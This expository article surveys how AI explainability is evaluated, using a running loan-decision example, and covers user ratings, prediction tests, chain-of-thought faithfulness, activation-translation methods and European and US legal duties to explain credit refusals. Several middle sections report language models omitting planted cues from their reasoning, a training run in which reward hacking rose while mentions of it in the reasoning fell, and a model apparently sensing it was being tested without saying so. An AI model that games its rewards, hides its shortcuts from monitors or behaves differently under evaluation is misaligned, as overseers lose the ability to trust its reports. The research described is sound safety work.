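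Questionnaires are easier to run than prediction tests. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) defines *explanation satisfaction* as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system. Users rate statements about whether an explanation is understandable, sufficiently detailed, complete, useful and accurate, among other things. Researchers who did not build the system separately judge the *goodness* of the explanation with a checklist. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) describes the framework as also having separate measures for users' mental models (their picture of how the system works) and for how well people perform with the system. An explanation should increase users' trust only where that trust is warranted.

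In 2020, Andreas Holzinger and colleagues proposed the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire about causal understanding designed with medicine in mind. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, for instance on whether the explanation included the relevant causes and whether they could understand it without help. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. Despite its name, the scale measures people's opinion of their causal understanding, so an applicant who believed the false letter about credit history could honestly give every statement a 5.

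In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) directly compared people's feelings about explanations with their performance. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for others to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. The right answers came from an online calculator, so participants were in effect learning to predict its output. After each of ten practice cases, one group read a useful explanation, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group read empty statements, such as that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". A third saw only the right answers. Everyone then took a test without help.

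| Explanations in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| useful | 2.52 years |
| none | 2.87 years |
| empty | 3.05 years |

People with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people with empty ones, but both groups were equally satisfied with the AI that explained the answers. The advantage of useful explanations over none was less certain, because it was significant for the bonuses participants earned (p = 0.036) but not for the size of their errors (p = 0.073). *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study with chess puzzles by the same researchers, also found that useful explanations led to higher scores than empty ones, with no significant difference in satisfaction.

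Some ratings did correlate with performance. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did people who said the explanations had helped them (−0.32). But average ratings on these questions did not differ significantly between people given useful explanations and people given empty ones. People may know roughly how well they are doing without knowing whether the explanations are the cause.

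Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points, so ratings did not clearly predict who would answer correctly. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who received information about an AI helper's confidence classified more cases correctly than people with no helper (82.5% against 78%), but self-reported understanding of the helper did not differ significantly between groups. *Transferable XAI* (2026) gave 222 people explanations designed to carry over from one subject to another. These explanations improved performance on several tests of understanding without changing how helpful or easy to use people found them.

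Taking a test can change how people rate their own understanding. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had seen explanations of single decisions overestimated their understanding, then lowered their ratings after answering questions about the system. A lender that surveys applicants right after they read their letters would therefore probably overestimate their understanding.

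Explanations sometimes improve both people's decisions and their sense of understanding the AI. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 68% to 74% and people's ratings of how well they understood the AI from 3.67 to 3.84. But nobody could have known from the ratings alone that decisions had improved.

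Many studies still rely on ratings. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found that 60 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own trust and understanding. Asking people to rate more qualities may not help much. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), explanations rated as satisfying also tended to be rated highly for feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust, possibly because people were giving their general impression each time.

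Ratings are still the right measure for some purposes. A prediction test won't reveal that applicants find a letter insulting or too long to read, and the letter can't help them if they throw it away.

### Objections to performance tests

Bin Rawshan and colleagues' results apply to the 340 people they kept after excluding 300 who failed a simple comprehension check. The check makes sense in an experiment about reasoning, but a lender also has to write explanations for people who would fail it.

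People's existing beliefs about a task also matter. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), people who saw an anonymised version of a task, and so had few intuitions about it, agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the normal version. Most loan applicants have firm ideas about why lenders refuse people, so results from tasks about mushrooms may not apply to them.

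People can also predict a model correctly without knowing what causes its decisions. Suppose that the applicants in a forward test who have a short credit history are exactly those with a low income or a missed payment. Someone who believes the false letter will predict every decision correctly. A counterfactual question exposes the mistake, because this person will expect a longer credit history to bring approval. But neither counterfactual questions nor the measures of faithfulness can distinguish the income-first lending program from the payments-first one. That difference doesn't matter to an applicant who only wants to know how to get a loan, but it may matter under Miller's definition, which concerns the cause of the decision.

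Conversely, a low score may reflect a laborious task rather than a misunderstanding of the model. In the apartment study, the people who saw all eight coefficients had complete information about the model but were the worst at guessing its predictions, perhaps because they couldn't do the arithmetic in their heads.

Finally, success on a simplified task may not carry over to a real one. In the apartment study, the model that people could predict best did not lead to better price estimates. According to Shymanski and colleagues, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, by Buçinca and colleagues, found that neither subjective ratings nor tests of people's mental models predicted well how people and AI performed together. Simulatability can therefore be a poor proxy for how useful an explanation is, as model size can be for simulatability.

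A lender could avoid this problem by testing the real task. It could randomly send refused applicants a letter giving either "low income" or both reasons, and record how many in each group apply again while they still have a mark that guarantees a refusal. The experiment would take months, and an applicant who understood the letter might still be unable to raise their income. But random assignment would make the two groups' circumstances similar on average, so fewer hopeless applications in one group would be good evidence that its letter had helped.

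## Explanations that language models give in words

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Unlike the models described so far, it can answer an applicant's questions, and it will explain any of its answers on request. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and writes "approve" or "refuse", and that the language model happens to make the same decisions as the formula.

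The lender could ask this model for a reason after each decision. It could also tell the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before deciding. Or it could use a separate program to translate the model's activations into English. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it reads and writes.

A reason given after a decision can't have caused it, so at best it correctly reports how the model made the decision. Reasoning written beforehand can be part of the cause, because the model processes its own words before it writes the decision, but it isn't always. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases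 in which the written steps contained an error that the model later corrected without comment, so those steps can't be a full account of how it got the answer.

### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of such explanations in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) describes how the tester adds a hint to a question and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

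In early experiments, models' explanations often left out what had influenced their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* recounts one in which researchers reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In another experiment, the prompt suggested an answer. Models usually chose it and wrote a justification, but they almost never acknowledged the suggestion, even though they would often have answered differently without it.

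Researchers have since made the scoring more exact. *CRoS* (2026) starts with questions that the model answers correctly and adds hints at wrong answers. The score is

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence / all changed answers

where a changed answer is one that moved from the correct answer to the hinted one.

For example, a tester might take 100 applicants whom the lender's language model approves and add a sentence to each file: "A colleague thinks we should refuse this applicant." If the model then refuses 40 of them, and its reasoning acknowledges the colleague's influence in 10 of those 40 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 cases don't count because the added sentence didn't change the decision, so there was no influence to acknowledge.

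Some of the 40 may have changed by chance, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. The tester can estimate how many by running the original files again. *CRoS* reduces a related problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. Unlike *CRoS*, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) hints at the correct answer. It adds "I think the answer is [correct answer] but I'm not sure" to questions that the model would otherwise get wrong, and looks for cases where this corrects the answer.

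The two studies also detect acknowledgements differently. *Two Regimes* searches the reasoning for references to the hint, while *CRoS* has another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. The second approach is stricter because it would not count reasoning that mentions the hint but denies that it mattered, such as "My colleague recommends a refusal, but I am relying only on the payment record."

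In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran the test on models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* finds that faithfulness depends on where and how the hint appears, so a model does not have a single fixed rate.

Omitting the hint is a failure, and Miller's point that good explanations leave out some causes doesn't excuse it, because these 40 applicants would have been approved without the colleague's opinion. Still, a low rate proves only that the reasoning omitted one cause, and the rest of it may be correct. A high rate doesn't prove that the explanations are true either. A model that ended every chain of thought with "I followed my colleague's advice" would score 100%, although the sentence would be false for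 the 60 applicants whose decisions didn't change.

The test can also detect only influences that someone thought to plant. In 2026, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to avoid this limitation by automatically searching for input features that change a model's decisions but don't appear in its reasoning.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can make omissions more common. Google described one case in October 2026, when Dragan and Popa (2026) published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A penalty for *reward hacking* had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training by a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without making it work. The evidence, in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

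The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. According to two more figures from the report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. Anyone who monitored the model by searching for such words would have concluded that reward hacking was declining when it had increased.

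If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model took 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts that its reasoning didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen slightly, from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run, the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. So the penalty was probably the cause, although the runs were small. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. A lender that trained its model to stop mentioning colleagues' opinions might likewise get explanations that omit those opinions, while the decisions remain just as biased.

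### Predicting answers to altered questions

The planted-cue test looks for one omission. A prediction test asks whether the explanation is useful as a whole. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adapts Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test to explanations that a language model gives of its own answers, with both people and other language models as judges. The measure is

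gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A negative gain means that the explanation misled the judge. A gain near zero is ambiguous, because the judge may already have been accurate without help.

Suppose a judge knows that the lender's language model refused the applicant (1, 1, 1) and must predict its decisions on the other seven possible applicants. Without an explanation, the judge always predicts a refusal.

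| Explanation | Correct predictions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 7 | – |
| "A low income or a missed payment is enough for a refusal." | 7 of 7 | +29 points |
| "We refuse people with a low income." | 5 of 7 | 0 |
| "We refuse people with a short credit history." | 3 of 7 | −29 points |

The sentence about low income gains nothing because the judge takes it to be the only reason for a refusal.

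Researchers can also test a model's explanation of itself by having it rewrite the input. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to change a text as little as possible so that their own prediction about it would change. The researchers could then run each model on its edited text to check whether it did. The lender's model would fail this test if it only raised the refused applicant's income, and pass if it also removed the missed payment. If it lengthened the credit history too, the application would still be approved, but the edit would no longer be minimal.

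Larger models were substantially more likely to change their own predictions, and they more often edited the words that mattered. All ten models came from two older families, LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5, and the tasks were limited to judging sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that such explanations can be useful evidence about behaviour, but that users should test them rather than assume they are reliable.

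Training can improve these explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) collected experiments in which researchers had edited a prompt and recorded whether the model's behaviour changed, then trained two models to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour. Both became substantially better at this than the original model, and the improvement carried over to planted hints, which they had not been trained on. The paper avoids calling this introspection. A model could learn to predict its own behaviour from many past cases, as an experienced loan officer learns to predict a colleague's.

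A self-explanation can predict most of a model's decisions and still omit a planted cue that caused the rest. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 files contain a colleague's note recommending refusal, all for applicants with neither a low income nor a missed payment, and that the model follows the note every time. The explanation "We refuse anyone with a low income or a missed payment" then correctly predicts 990 of the 1,000 decisions. It never mentions the note, which is the only cause of refusal in the other ten files, so its acknowledgement rate is zero.

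An explanation can just as easily acknowledge the cue without helping a reader predict decisions. From "My colleague's note influenced me, and so did your income and payment record", a reader can't tell which combinations lead to a refusal, so their predictions may not improve at all. An applicant who plans to apply again needs an explanation that improves those predictions. An auditor looking for a forbidden influence, such as the applicant's surname, needs a test that will find it even if it affects only one file in a hundred.

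### Predicting a neuron from its description

When a model's own words leave out a cause, its internal activity might reveal it. The oldest way to put this activity into words is to describe one small part at a time, such as a neuron, which is a unit that outputs a single number for each piece of text. A researcher looks for what the texts with high numbers have in common. Doing this by hand is impractical for large models, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write and score the descriptions.

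A researcher can score a description of a neuron by testing how well it predicts the neuron's activity. Suppose the description is "mentions of Colorado". A second program receives this description and the sentence "She drove from Colorado to Utah", but not the neuron's real activity. It predicts high activity at "Colorado" and none elsewhere. The researcher repeats this on many sentences and compares the predictions with the real activity, for example by correlating them.

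Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used simulations of this kind, among other tests, and concluded that neurons are more predictable and easier to describe than most researchers had assumed. One of their examples is a neuron that usually responds to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. If 50 words in a long text refer to Colorado and one to a tornado, a description that mentions only Colorado predicts almost all of the neuron's activity but leaves out one of its causes. A high score has the same weakness here as it does for the lender's explanation.

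### Turning a whole state into a paragraph

Descriptions of single neurons don't combine into a readable account of what a model is doing at a given moment. *LatentQA* instead trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Researchers can check these answers when they already know the truth, for instance because they wrote the instructions the other model received, but this limits training and testing to facts that somebody knows.

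Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. Their method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and has to work out the original numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

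FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − r‖² / average of ‖h − m‖²

Here h is the real activation, r is the reconstruction, m is the average activation, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the average is (0, 0), so guessing the average gives an error of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The reconstructor produces (0.2, 0.4) from the text "a poem about an animal", with an error of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. It produces (0.5, 0.5) from "a couplet that will rhyme with 'rabbit'", with an error of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The vague text therefore scores 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, and the specific one scores 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. The trained systems in the study averaged between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 before the main stage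 of training.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even meaningful. The two copies could develop a private code that carried the information in the order of the sentences. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the texts, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

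A text can also identify an activation, as a fingerprint identifies a person, without explaining what the activation does (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The best way to check for this is to change the text and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the second, the text translation of its activations already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited texts, and added the difference to the model's real activations. The second line, which had originally ended in "a starving rabbit", became "His hunger was like a ferocious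 mouse". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment makes this explanation less plausible, because its edit didn't mention any number the model went on to write. The user asked for a random odd number, but the researchers had planted a formula in the instructions that rewarded even ones. The model answered 42 without mentioning the reward, though the translation of its activity did mention it. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation and adjusted the activity to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. Random adjustments of the activity had less effect.

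### False details and useful themes

The translations often contain false statements. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text the model had processed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often correct than specific claims, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the translations of neighbouring words. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to check individual claims. All these checks concern claims about the text, and nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

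More training does not necessarily improve the translations. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continued, the translations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but added more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a substantial but roughly constant rate of false claims. Both results mean that translations that are better for prediction are not necessarily more truthful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether translations reveal that a hint has misled a model, or that the model has made something up without saying so. All their measures improved early in training, but some later got worse.

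The reconstruction score may be part of the problem. A reconstructor that has to give a single answer scores best by giving the average of all the activations compatible with a text. Lek and colleagues point out that two texts can be compatible with different sets of activations and still have the same average and the same best score. They propose having the reconstructor model the whole range of compatible activations instead.

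*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) replaces descriptions with examples. A trained model writes a text that should produce a pattern of activity similar to a given one, and the researcher runs the original model on the text to check. On activations not used in training, these examples matched the patterns better than a natural language autoencoder or a search through existing texts. This check is much more direct than reconstruction, but someone still has to work out what the examples have in common.

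An unreliable translation can still be useful for some purposes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the translations, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

About 16% of the time in a safety test involving destructive actions, the translations also contained signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, though the model never wrote this. Such signs appeared 26% of the time on a set of coding problems and less than 1% of the time in real conversations. No one can directly observe whether the model thought it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked indirectly by rewriting some of the tests to be more realistic. The signs became less common, as they had expected.

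Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic is putting more effort into monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a complete account of how models work, but now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. When Anthropic introduced its translation method in May 2026, it had already used the method to audit two models before their release. But it considered the method too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, and it looked for other evidence of what the translations suggested before fully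 trusting them.

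## What courts, regulators and standards require

European and American laws require lenders to give refused applicants some kind of explanation, whether or not researchers agree on what explainability is. Standards bodies and financial regulators have written their own definitions. Most of these refer to a person's understanding, and none sets a minimum score for an explanation.

### Official definitions

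The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have jointly defined explainability twice. Their 2022 vocabulary for artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC 22989, defines it as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. Their *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) defines it as the property of a system that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

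Both definitions are qualitative. The 2025 definition is closer to Chazette and colleagues' because it refers to a particular audience, and it requires more than a list of factors. If a lender writes to a refused applicant, "The important factors were your income, your payment record and your credit history," the letter arguably meets the 2022 definition, since all three influenced the score. It doesn't meet the 2025 definition, because the applicant can't tell from it why the lender refused.

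The 2025 definition is easier to meet in another respect. The older wording requires the system to express something, but a note in the newer document says that explainability methods also include "the enabling of interpretations". If the audience is a numerate auditor, the lender could satisfy the 2025 definition by handing over the formula.

NIST, the US standards agency, published four principles for explainable systems in 2021:

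1. The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. The people who are meant to receive these explanations can understand them.
3. The explanations correctly reflect why the system produced an output, or how it works.
4. The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Accuracy is a separate principle, so the letter that blamed a short credit history fails even if every applicant finds it clear. The fourth principle concerns when a system should give an answer. If an applicant leaves the income field blank, for example, the lender should pass the application to an employee instead of letting the program guess.

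Financial regulators disagree about who has to understand a model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, collects several of their definitions of explainability, along with one from the OECD.

| Body | What explainability means | Who has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| US regulatory agencies, jointly | how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs | not specified |
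| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (US) | how far people reasonably understand the AI's processes and outcomes | bank staff |
| OECD | easily understood information about how the system arrived at an outcome | the people affected |
| Prudential Regulation Authority (UK) | how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms | not specified |

The lending formula alone would satisfy the first definition. A lender could meet the second by training its loan officers, without telling applicants anything.

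Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for how far someone can explain *why* a model produced an output, and "interpretability" for how far people can understand *how* its inner workings produced it. They point out that NIST assigned "how" and "why" the other way round in 2023. A bank that promises its supervisors an "interpretable" model should therefore define the term.

### How supervisors view existing methods

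These methods matter to supervisors, who must judge whether a bank understands the models it relies on. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of techniques such as SHAP and LIME. The explanations may misrepresent the model's decision, change drastically after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for a wider population. There is no generally accepted measure of whether they are correct, and misleading ones can look plausible. The researchers still consider the techniques useful, and expect that when supervisors ask whether a model is explainable, the answer will in many cases be "yes, to a certain extent". The extent required depends on the context and on who is asking.

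Most of the reviewed guidelines on managing model risk never mention explainability, but many of their requirements assume it. For instance, a bank's board is expected to understand the bank's models well enough to challenge them. The requirements are stricter for riskier models, and complexity counts as a risk, so models that are harder to explain need more explanation.

Buying a model from another company makes it harder to understand. In a British survey that the paper cites, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a bank must fully understand such a model before treating it as fit for purpose. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to check the model using the best information available.

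Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could allow complex models with limited explainability if the models perform better and the bank adds safeguards. They would consider restricting such models when they are used in calculating how much capital a bank must hold. Rudin would probably object that this assumes a trade-off between explainability and accuracy, which often disappears on data like credit records. A supervisor could address this by asking the bank to show that it had tried a simple model first.

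For customers, the paper favours counterfactuals, such as telling a mortgage applicant how much lower their debt would have had to be. It also quotes insurance supervisors' example of an insurer telling a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on their premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. Percentages make more sense for a premium, which is an amount of money, than for a refusal. Using the Shapley values, the lender could tell our applicant that low income and the missed payment contributed 43% each and the short credit history 14%. The applicant might conclude that a higher income would get them almost halfway to a loan, when by itself it would leave their score at 0.8.

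### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on how much a company must explain. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness too low.

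The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The customer, CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to provide this information. The agency went to court, arguing that its trade secrets exempted it from telling her more. It had told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019, the court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

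That decision became final, but the agency provided nothing further. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, refused to act because it thought the agency had already met its obligation. CK then took the matter to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the exact ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

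The Vienna court also noticed that the information CK had received showed she had very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal. The court asked the CJEU what counts as "meaningful information", whether CK must be able to verify it, and what happens when a company claims it is a trade secret.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to obtain a particular result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A company can't meet this requirement merely by sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the process doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. If the agency in the case had used a different profile from the one it showed CK,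 it had to explain how it obtained the real result.

The judges reached this conclusion partly by comparing translations. The word for "meaningful" emphasises usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Spanish, while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also considered the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their point of view, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

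The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the Court allowed but didn't require.

The CJEU ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access when access would compromise a trade secret.

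The requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" rules out the false letter about credit history. However, the Court did not say that people must receive enough information to verify an explanation themselves. People have a separate right to check their personal data, and data protection authorities can demand any information they need from a company. An applicant who gets a false letter therefore has a right to a true explanation, but may need a regulator or a judge to discover that the letter was false.

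The administrative court in Wiesbaden, Germany, has since applied the right to the credit agency SCHUFA. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court found that SCHUFA had not adequately explained the factors and weighting behind a consumer's score of 85.96%. A lender had refused the consumer a €5,000 loan.

### Applying the ruling to the lending model

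Suppose the lender follows the Court's suggestion and works out how different data would have changed the result for the applicant (1, 1, 1).

| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| higher income | 0.8 | refusal |
| no missed payment | 0.8 | refusal |
| longer credit history | 0.7 | refusal |
| higher income and no missed payment | 0.2 | approval |

A lender that tries only one change at a time could truthfully report that none of them would have helped, and the applicant might conclude that their case was hopeless. The judgment doesn't specify how many items a company should vary at once, but someone who wants to contest this refusal needs the last row of the table. If the missed payment is a clerical error, for example, correcting it won't change the outcome unless the applicant also shows that their income is higher than the lender thought.

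The last row may still not be enough for a complete explanation. The judgment says that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the Court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how it used them. The lender did use the credit history, even though it could not affect the decision. A safer letter would read:

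"We used your income, your payment record and the length of your credit history. We refuse anyone who has a low income or has recently missed a payment, and both apply to you. You would have got the loan with a higher income and no recent missed payments. The length of your credit history made no difference."

This letter states the rule without the numbers 0.6 and 0.1, so the lender can keep its formula secret. A longer chain of calculations would be more complete but probably less useful to the applicant, and the Court considers a complete explanation insufficient if the applicant cannot understand it.

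### Two newer European rights

The GDPR right that CK relied on covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In the earlier SCHUFA case (2023), the CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly, so a credit agency's score can itself count as one if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Two newer laws cover decisions in which people play a larger part.

| Provision | Decisions covered | What the company must explain |
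|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | decisions with similar effects, based on the output of a listed high-risk system, that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | what part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and what the decision mainly consisted of |
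| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision |

The AI Act doesn't say how much a decision must depend on a high-risk system's output for the right to explanation to apply. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, describes the right as covering decisions "primarily based" on such systems, which may be narrower than the Act's wording.

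The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, but Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, therefore concludes that Article 18(8) of the directive applies instead of Article 86 in consumer lending. *Déjà vu?*, which compares Article 86 with the GDPR, finds that Article 86 adds to people's existing protection. These views are compatible because Article 86 also covers decisions outside lending. For instance, it could help a job applicant if a manager made the final decision after consulting a high-risk system.

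The two rights also start at different times. EU countries must apply their national versions of the directive from 20 November 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for these systems, so lawyers could argue that it applies earlier, but people should be able to rely on it from 2 December 2027 at the latest.

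### American refusal notices

An American lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues trace this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a federal rule called Regulation B implements it. Legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons. The notices are also meant to show applicants where they fell short and help them spot errors.

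The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives for denying credit to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, it may name only factors the system scored, and it must name every factor that was a principal reason. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

For our applicant, an American notice would only need to give "low income" and "a recent missed payment" as reasons. The lender also scored "short credit history", but a notice that gave only that reason would omit both principal reasons. An American notice is therefore a rationale. The lender doesn't have to add that either reason was enough by itself for a refusal, so an applicant could receive a lawful notice, find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused because of the missed payment. A letter that followed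 the CJEU's suggestion would have warned them, if the lender had tested both changes together.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, clarified in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons also applies to decisions made by complex algorithms. In May 2025 it withdrew this guidance and a related 2023 document, along with much of its other guidance. A 2026 rule then removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its effects. According to Shanklin and colleagues, neither change affected the duty to send notices, the official interpretation or the ban on treating people differently because of characteristics such as race. Lenders therefore still have to give applicants accurate reasons, whether they use a neural network or a simple formula.

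### A bank's method for choosing reasons

A lender with hundreds of features has to decide which ones count as the principal reasons. Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that uses a version of Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. It has three steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as several measures of credit history.
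2. Work out how far the applicant's score is from the score of an approved reference profile, and divide this gap among the factors. The score here is the log-odds, a rescaled version of the predicted probability of default.
3. Name the factors with the largest shares, up to a fixed number.

Shanklin and colleagues examined how far American law supports this procedure. They focused on which reference profile to use and how to treat factors that interact.

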